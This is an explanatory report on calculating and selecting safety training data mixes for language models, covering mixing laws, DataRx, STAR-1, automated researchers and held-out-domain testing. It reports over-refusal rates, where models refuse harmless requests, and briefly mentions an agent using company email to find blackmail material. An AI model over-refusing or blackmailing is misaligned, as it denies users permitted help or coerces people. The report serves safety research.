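Developers can calculate good shares when they want a low average loss and have held-out examples of every category. In one set of experiments, calculated shares for math, code and general instructions came within 1%, on average, of the best mix found by trial and error. These methods are much less reliable for safety, because a small change in loss can come with a large change in behavior. They also can't set a share for a category that developers haven't thought to test.

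### Three ways to calculate a mix

Each mix produces a different model, and the developer wants the mix whose model does best on held-out data. Training a full model on every mix would take far too much compute, so all the methods rely on substitutes that need less. Most of these methods come from pretraining, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* sorts them by whether they fix the shares before training or change them during it.

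DoReMi (2023) fixes the shares in advance by looking after the worst category:

1. Take a reference model that performs reasonably well.
2. Train a small model, the proxy, and regularly measure its excess loss in each category, which is its loss minus the reference model's.
3. Give more weight to the categories with the largest excess loss.
4. Average the weights over the whole run and use them as the shares for the large model.

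In symbols, the proxy's training aims for

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_k q_k\,\big[L_k(\theta) - L_k^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

This is group DRO with the reference loss $L_k^{\text{ref}}$ subtracted. Corrado and colleagues use the same idea for DPO, but they also ignore any pair on which the general model already does as well as the specialist trained on the pair's dataset.

A second family, from 2024, predicts the loss of untried mixes from small runs. Data mixing laws assume that the loss on test category $i$ follows a fixed formula:

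$$L_i(w) = c_i + a_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} w_j\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of category $j$, $c_i$ is a floor on the loss that no mix can get below, and $a_i$ sets how much the mix matters. If $a_i$ is positive, a negative $t_{ij}$ means that more data from category $j$ lowers the loss on category $i$. The developer trains small models on several mixes, fits the constants, and solves for the shares with the lowest predicted loss. RegMix replaces the formula with a regression model, usually built from decision trees, and uses that model to search candidate mixes. RegMix assumes that mixes rank in the same order for small and large models.

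Online methods adjust the shares during training. One, ODM, samples more from categories whose loss has recently fallen the most, while another, GRAPE, favors the categories that are improving most slowly. A rare safety category that the model learns slowly would therefore get less data under ODM and more under GRAPE.

According to the survey, learned mixes usually beat simple rules but often stop working well when the model, data or goal changes. When resources are tight, people still usually start by sampling all categories equally or in proportion to their size. Some recent progress has reduced the computing power needed more than it has improved quality. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), a new method averaged 48.50% on pretraining benchmarks, against 48.22% for RegMix, but needed less than 1% of the computing power to find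 its mix.

### A formula for fine-tuning data

Li and colleagues adapted the curve-fitting approach to SFT in 2025. Their formula treats data from other domains as equivalent to some smaller amount of a domain's own data. With $N$ tokens in total and $N_i$ from domain $i$, the predicted loss is

$$L_i = C_i\Big(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\Big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

The large bracket is the domain's effective data. Its first term is the domain's own tokens, and its second is the effective data transferred from everything else. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, $C_i$ sets the size of the remaining loss, and $\beta_i$ sets how quickly that remainder falls.

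Fitting the constants took 13 short training runs. The first used 660,000 tokens from each of three domains: general instructions, math and code. Each of the other 12 changed only one domain, to a third, a half, twice or three times that amount. A standard solver then finds the shares that minimize the sum of the predicted losses at the full budget.

They tested this on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens, and compared the results with a grid search over 21 mixes. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, averaged 0.66% higher than with the best mix in the grid. The detailed results show that this is the gap in overall perplexity, although the paper's abstract describes it as a per-domain gap. Measured against the best result for each domain separately, the gap averages about 1.9%, a harsher standard because different mixes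 are best for different domains.

This is a good result for 13 short runs, but it doesn't show that the formula finds the best shares precisely. For one of the Llama models, the fitted values of $\beta_i$ were only 0.043 to 0.051, so doubling a domain's effective data removes about 3% of its reducible loss. When loss falls this slowly, many mixes are nearly as good as the best one.

The gap also grew with the budget, from an average of 0.27% at 5 million tokens to 1.08% at 200 million. For the smallest model it reached 2.1%, over a quarter of the grid search's improvement from using 40 times as much data.

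The fitting method may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues vary one domain while keeping the others at a fixed size, so the amount of transferred data is constant. Many pairs of $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ give the same constant and fit the small runs equally well, but they predict different amounts of transfer at 200 million tokens.

Repetition can also make small runs misleading. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, studied pretraining mixes of web text and a small set of Wikipedia articles. Longer runs repeat the articles more often, which lowers the articles' best share of the mix. When the researchers tuned the mix for a 1.17-billion-parameter model on a run one sixteenth as long, their web share was off by 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. They then shrank the set of articles by the same factor, so that the short run repeated it as often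 as the full run would, and the error fell to 0.10. This correction made the prediction worse for their smallest model, with 30 million parameters.

Safety data is often scarce enough that a short test run repeats each example far less than the full run does. Suppose a developer has 2,000 safety examples and plans a run of 400,000 examples, 10% of them about safety. The full run uses each safety example 20 times, but a test run one sixteenth as long uses each about once. To match the full run's repetition, the test run would need to use only 125 distinct safety examples.

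### An example with two domains

Even with a perfect formula, the developer must choose a goal, and a different goal can give completely different shares. Suppose a common and a rare domain share $N$ training items, and the error in each domain is one divided by the square root of its amount of effective data. The developer minimizes the weighted average error, with a weight of 90% on the common domain and 10% on the rare one.

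Without transfer, giving the common domain a share $w$ leads to an average error proportional to

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{w}} + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1-w}}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $w/(1-w) = 9^{2/3} \approx 4.3$, so the common domain gets about 81% of the data. That is less than its 90% weight because extra data has diminishing returns. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a more general theoretical result that training on proportions different from those in the test almost always improves test performance.

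Now suppose each item also counts as half an item for the other domain. The common domain then has effective data $N(1+w)/2$ and the rare one has $N(2-w)/2$. The slope would be zero only at $w \approx 1.44$, but a share can't exceed 1, so the best mix gives all the data to the common domain. If the goal is instead to minimize the larger of the two errors, each domain gets half the data. The errors below are in units of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

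| Transfer | Goal | Common domain's share | Common error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest weighted average | 81% | 1.11 | 2.31 |
| None | Lowest worse error | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Half | Lowest weighted average | 100% | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Half | Lowest worse error | 50% | 1.15 | 1.15 |

When the developer optimizes the average, the rare domain gets no data of its own once an item from one domain is worth about 23% as much to the other. This makes the average a risky goal when transfer is uncertain. If the developer assumes 50% transfer and the true figure is zero, the rare domain ends up with no effective data.

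Li and colleagues prove a theorem they call "No Domains Left Behind", but it still allows the rare domain to get no data. It shows that a domain gets no data only if adding data there would help the total no more than adding it elsewhere, and that is true of the rare domain here. Their experiments avoid the problem partly by giving every domain's loss equal weight.

### Does a lower loss mean safer behavior?

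Li and colleagues also recalculated the shares for Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes a safety category. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B. Lower perplexity is better. The safety score is the average of the scores on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Mix | Safety share of tokens | Safety perplexity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
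| Original | 4.7% | 2.21 | 47.4 |
| Equal tokens per category | 16.7% | 2.31 | 49.0 |
| Equal examples per category | 6.0% | 2.38 | 51.8 |
| Calculated | 25.3% | 2.23 | 52.7 |

The original mix had the best safety perplexity but the worst safety score. The calculated mix had the best safety score, which the loss on safety data would not have predicted. For precise instruction following, the calculated mix lowered perplexity from 2.17 to 2.06, yet the model's score on IFEval, the matching test, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, because they had to repeat this small category many times.

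On another collection, Orca, the calculated mix gave the same model the lowest average perplexity of the four mixes, but its safety score was 44.3, compared with 51.1 for the original mix. Neither test behind these safety scores measures how often a model fulfills harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, so the true effect on safety could be better or worse.

A model's behavior can change a lot while its average loss barely changes. Suppose a safe reply has 50 tokens and the first one decides whether the model refuses. Raising that token's probability from 50% to 90% cuts the harmful response rate from 50% to 10%. The average loss falls by only $\log(0.9/0.5)/50 \approx 0.012$, which improves perplexity by 1.2%. Gaps of about this size count as near-optimal in the SFT experiments.

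Another difficulty is that the formulas may not match how harmful responses change with the share of safety data. In *GR-SAP*, harmful responses usually followed a U shape, with the lowest rate at a safety ratio of about 0.1. But in Li and colleagues' formula, more safety data lowers the predicted safety loss at nearly every share, and a data mixing law can only rise or only fall as a developer moves steadily from one mix toward another. RegMix's decision trees could fit a U-shaped curve, but only if the small runs measured harmful responses and not just loss.

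To account for over-refusal, the developer would have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the held-out data and limit both kinds of error separately, since an average lets one make up for the other. Menezes and colleagues did this by hand on a small scale when they compared six mixes on both measures. None of these methods can help with a type of harm that is missing from the held-out data, because there is no measured error to minimize.

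### Optimizing for behavior directly

Some newer methods choose the shares using test scores instead of loss. For *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 512 times, each time on 100,000 Tülu 3 examples with random shares of code, instruction following, math, knowledge and safety. They estimated how each share affects the average score on six abilities, including safety, given the difficulty and quality of the available data. One version of their method calculates the shares from these estimates. The other predicts the scores of 100,000 random mixes and averages the shares of the 100 mixes with the highest predicted scores.

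They used the results to choose mixes for larger datasets and compared these mixes with those chosen by the older methods. The table gives the same small model's scores after training on 400,000 examples. The last column covers benchmarks that were not used to choose the CausalMix shares.

| Mix | Average, benchmarks used for tuning | Safety alone | Average, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30.5 | 27.8 | 24.7 |
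| Best of the 512 small runs | 26.1 | 17.3 | 27.1 |
| RegMix | 26.8 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| DoReMi | 30.3 | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| ODM | 26.9 | 12.6 | 25.5 |
| Li and colleagues' shares | 32.6 | 41.6 | 25.8 |
| CausalMix, calculated | 33.4 | 43.5 | 24.3 |
| CausalMix, searched | 30.7 | 26.0 | 26.9 |

Tuning the mix for certain benchmark scores improved those scores, but the mix with the highest average on them had the lowest average on the other benchmarks, and the mix with the lowest had the highest. The mix from the best of the 512 small runs scored more than four points below equal shares. Choosing the top result from hundreds of noisy runs favors lucky ones, and the best shares may have changed with the larger dataset.

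The safety scores are also unstable. The two CausalMix versions use the same estimates, yet their scores differ by over 17 points here. Their order reversed with a 7-billion-parameter model and 800,000 examples, where the searched version scored 61.0 and the other scored 57.7. Both beat equal shares on safety (53.5), but equal shares had the best average of all eight mixes on the other benchmarks.

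In reinforcement learning, the loss is an even worse guide. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the loss they use, GRPO, is about zero both when every attempt at a prompt succeeds and when every attempt fails. A method that set shares by this loss couldn't distinguish a task the model has mastered from one it can't do at all. Their Multi-Task GRPO therefore uses the rewards instead. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math, science questions and pattern puzzles, its accuracy on the worst task was 12.6 points higher than with the strongest alternative. A program can check the answers to all these tasks. Ramesh and colleagues leave open whether the method works when answers can't be checked this way, or whether it protects tasks outside the mix.

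Developers can also choose a share without calculating it. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a safety specialist whose reinforcement learning mix was fixed at 5% safety tasks, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. This training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage, which combined several specialists into one model, reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the drop in compliance. Shares that look best after one stage may therefore not be best for the finished model.

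Model size also mattered. In early versions, enlarging the safety specialist from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, nearly halved over-refusal. A mix chosen to limit over-refusal in the smaller model would probably have included less safety data than the larger model could train on without refusing too often.

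## How should data be chosen for domains that are rare or missing?

A small set of safety examples works best when its responses are reliable and the model handles its prompts badly before training. Covering many kinds of risk probably helps too, though the evidence for that is weaker. But a selection rule can only choose from examples the developer already has. To find out whether safe behavior extends to domains missing from the data, the developer has to leave some domains out of training and test the model on them.

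### Choosing what the model gets wrong

*DataRx* is for developers who fine-tune a chat model on a task such as math or translation and add one safety example per 100 task examples. The researchers first tried a crude rule, sorting harmful prompts from Aegis, an open safety dataset, by whether the model already refused them. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training worked better on prompts the model had answered harmfully than on prompts it had refused.

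The full method replaces this yes-or-no sorting with a score. It starts with 100 refusals of harmful prompts and 100 harmful answers. At each layer $l$ of the model, it averages the activations for each group, which gives a refusal center $C_r^l$ and a compliance center $C_c^l$. Any prompt $x$ with response $y$ then gets the score

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(x,y),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(h^l(x,y),C_c^l\big)\Big]$$

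Here $h^l(x,y)$ is the activation at the end of the response, $L$ is the number of layers, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A candidate's priority is the score of the dataset's response minus the score of the model's own response to the same prompt.

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so the priority was 0.24. For a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, the model refused but the dataset's supposedly safe response complied, so the priority was −0.27. The priority score therefore identifies the model's weak spots and moves badly labeled examples to the bottom.

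The table gives harmful response rates averaged over seven fine-tuning tasks. The "balanced" method keeps only refusals of harmful requests, then samples equally from each harm type.

| Model | Safety dataset | No safety data | Random | Balanced | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
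| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |

Random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe, probably because many of the responses aren't refusals. The balanced method removes those responses, so its advantage over random selection doesn't show that balance itself helps. With Aegis, the better dataset, DataRx beat the balanced method by only one to three points. The choice of dataset often mattered more than the selection rule. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis worked better than the best examples from BeaverTails.

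In a separate test, the researchers ranked examples only by the score of the dataset's response. Also considering the model's own response lowered the average harmful response rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% for Llama with BeaverTails. Targeting the model's weak spots therefore has a benefit beyond that of picking clear refusals.

The researchers also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on grade-school math. With BeaverTails, harmful responses increased as the share rose, and DataRx reduced this effect. With Aegis, a few examples greatly reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes raised the rate again. Over-refusal generally increased as safety improved. The researchers suspect that the selected Aegis examples covered too few risks, so the model overfitted to them. They didn't test this, but their selection rule scores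 each example separately, so 50 versions of the same request could all rank near the top.

### Covering more kinds of risk

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) filtered for quality first and balance second. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered each request using a written policy for its harm category. GPT-4o graded the answers on safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

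To cut these to 1,000, the researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest removal score. Let $p_c$ be the share of the data in the example's harm category and $p_s$ the share from its source. The score is $p_c\,p_s$ if both shares are above average, and zero otherwise. With eight categories and 18 sources, the average shares are 12.5% and 5.6%. An example scores 0.06 if its category has 30% of the data and its source has 20%. If its source has only 2%, it scores zero and stays. The rule keeps examples from rare groups but can't add more, so the final dataset is more balanced than the original but still uneven.

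Across five reasoning models, training on these 1,000 examples cut the average harmful response rate from 46% to 6%. Quality clearly mattered, since the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 16.1% after training on 1,000 examples with an average grade of 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.7% after training on the top-graded set. We don't know how much diversity contributed, because Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison between their balanced set and 1,000 random examples from the same 2,368.

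Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tested coverage more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that each prompt activates in a Llama model. A feature counted as safety-related if it was active in a larger fraction of safety prompts than of general ones. Their rule then repeatedly picks the prompt with the highest value of

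$$\frac{\text{safety features not yet covered}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A ten-word prompt with five new features scores 0.5. If the rule picks it, a similar ten-word prompt with only one further feature drops to 0.1. Unlike the DataRx rule, this rule therefore discourages near-duplicates. Dividing by the number of words keeps it from favoring long prompts just because they activate more features.

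Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 1,200 examples from the same dataset. The table shows the rates of harmful responses to plain requests and jailbreaks from two benchmarks, and the average across their six tests.

| Selection rule | S-Eval, plain | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD, plain | SALAD, jailbreaks | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 24.3% | 3.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
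| Fewest features | 6.8% | 26.4% | 2.3% | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| Clusters by meaning | 7.5% | 24.4% | 2.7% | 17.8% | 12.2% |
| Most features | 9.3% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| Most features per word | 6.4% | 17.3% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 8.9% |

Coverage seems to help mainly against jailbreaks. On plain requests, picking the examples with the fewest features worked better than picking randomly, which is hard to explain if coverage is what matters. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

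### Adding harmless requests

The final dataset has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless requests that look dangerous. A language model makes the harmless ones by rewriting a request until a safety classifier flags it, and another model checks that the result is still harmless. Li and colleagues chose these numbers by testing different amounts. With safety data alone, the harmful response rate on their validation prompts fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 0.85% with 1,200, then only to 0.70% with 1,800. When they kept 1,200 safety examples and varied the number of harmless ones, over-refusal fell from 4.0% with 600 to 1.4% with 1,200. With 1,400 it was 1.8%, which is only two more refused prompts. So 1,200 of each is a reasonable choice, but not a precise optimum.

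The next table shows how a Llama model did on outside benchmarks after training on 2,400 examples of different kinds.

| Training examples | Harmful response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, chosen at random | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| Safety, chosen by features | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half safety, half harmless | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmless only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

At this size, choosing safety examples by their features made almost no difference to harmful responses, which were already rare. Most of the final dataset's advantage over random safety data came from the harmless requests.

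In these results, over-refusal was 1.4% on validation prompts made the same way as the training prompts, but averaged 27.7% on five outside benchmarks. The training settings also differed, but a gap this large suggests that a validation set built like the training set is a poor test of missing domains.

### Automated researchers

Developers can also have AI agents search for the data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). The agents chose the data and the training method for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers.

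For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so agents couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

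Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 94% used examples built from templates, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the trained model's own outputs. More than half used matched pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the feature that should change the answer. The best deception method, for example, put either a true or a false statement into the same text, so the model had to learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The typical training set size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For most failures, methods with more data didn't score higher.

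Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Because Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on this test for almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

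This generalization seems to depend on optimizing for several tests at once. When the agents had only one prompt injection benchmark to optimize for, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In three similar experiments on jailbreaks, there was also almost no average improvement on unseen tests.

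A failure in a rare domain may call for a different training method rather than better data. On sycophancy, agents that could choose any permitted data but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap. They reached 18.7% when they could also train the model to match a reference model's output probabilities, and 26.4% with no restriction on method. These results come from single runs on one small model.

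In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 controlled only the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence of generalization because the early version had already had some alignment training and the search optimized for the same kind of audit that gave the final score. Success on small models also may not carry over to production models. The Decoder reports that the winning method in an earlier Anthropic study, on a different problem, had no effect on production models.

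### Testing on domains left out of training

These results suggest a procedure for checking a safety mix:

1. List the domains where people will use the model. Each domain should combine a harm type, a language and a setting.
2. Divide them into training domains, trial domains and final domains. Only the training domains supply examples.
3. Train the model, then measure harmful responses and over-refusal in the trial domains.
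4. Add data for the trial domains that fail, retrain the model, and test it on new prompts.
5. Once all choices are final, test the model on the final domains.

The developer should hold out whole domains, because a random split of the examples would put the same domains in both the training and test data. It also helps to check the training data for examples from the held-out domains, as Del Pinal and colleagues did.

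The final domains are necessary because the trial domains influence the mix, so scores on the trial domains will look too good. Claude's scores on a blackmail test also looked too good when Anthropic trained it on dilemmas similar to the test.

A developer can measure how much safety reaches a trial domain without any examples from it. Let $h_0$ be the harmful response rate before training, $h_{\text{out}}$ the rate after training without the domain, and $h_{\text{in}}$ the rate after training with it. The fraction of the improvement that comes from transfer is

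$$T = \frac{h_0 - h_{\text{out}}}{h_0 - h_{\text{in}}}$$

In an invented example, a developer can use 2,400 safety examples and gives 400 to each of six training domains, all in English chat. Every test domain has 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. A domain passes if the 95% confidence interval for its harmful response rate is entirely below 10%.

| Domain | Role | Before training | First mix | Second mix |
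|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English chat | Trial | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | Trial | 74% | 5% | 5% |
| Malware, with tools | Trial | 85% | 31% | 5% |
| Fraud, Swahili chat | Trial | 70% | 38% | 6% |
| Weapons, long conversations | Final | not tested | not tested | 5% |
| Fraud, Yoruba with tools | Final | not tested | not tested | 24% |

After training on the first mix, the model fails on malware with tools and fraud in Swahili. The developer adds 300 examples of each and cuts the six original domains to 300 each, which keeps the total at 2,400. The model then passes on both. Transfer from the original domains had already provided about 68% of the improvement on malware and 50% on Swahili fraud. If over-refusal stays near 5% throughout, the gains don't come from blanket refusal.

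Results on the trial domains now suggest that the mix is ready, but the final test shows a serious gap in Yoruba. The developer can't tell from this test whether the language or the tools caused the gap, and would have to test Yoruba chat and Swahili with tools separately to find out. The developer could release the model without tool use in Yoruba, or add Yoruba data. Adding the data would let this domain influence the mix, so the developer would then need a new final domain.

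The selection rules are useful in step 4. Within a failing domain, the developer can choose prompts that the model answers badly, check the responses, avoid near-duplicates and include harmless lookalikes. If the domain has no data, someone has to write or generate it. In *DataRx*, the selection rule also worked on generated examples, reducing the average harmful response rate across the three models from 25% to 19%.

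Developers can also improve a model's behavior in a rare or missing domain without adding data from that domain. Training Claude on ethical advice in chat improved its behavior as an agent, as did adding unused tools to its safety tasks. Kumar and colleagues' easy-to-hard curriculum made models safer on rare harm types without new examples. Developers can calculate the best share for each category only once they have test prompts for the domain.

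### Domains nobody has thought of

The main weakness of this procedure is that nobody can hold out a domain they haven't thought of. Even a perfect result on the final domains would be limited evidence about others. Suppose the final domains were a random sample of all the domains the model will meet, and all $m$ of them passed. The developer could then say with 95% confidence only that the fraction of domains where the model fails is below

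$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

The limit is 78% for two domains, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. Adding prompts to each domain doesn't improve it, so many small domains are more informative here than a few large ones.

The real situation is worse because a developer's list isn't a random sample, and the domains missing from it are probably the ones least like the training data. A list of chat topics, however long, wouldn't have included an agent that reads company email and finds material for blackmail. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, so automated researchers have nothing to optimize for.

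Outside testers, usage logs and auditors that invent scenarios can all add domains to the list. After release, incident reports can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident comes from a new domain is the number of domains seen exactly once divided by the number of incidents. If 12 domains appear once each among 200 incidents, the estimate is 6%. It assumes that people keep using the model in the same ways, and it leaves out harm that nobody notices or reports.
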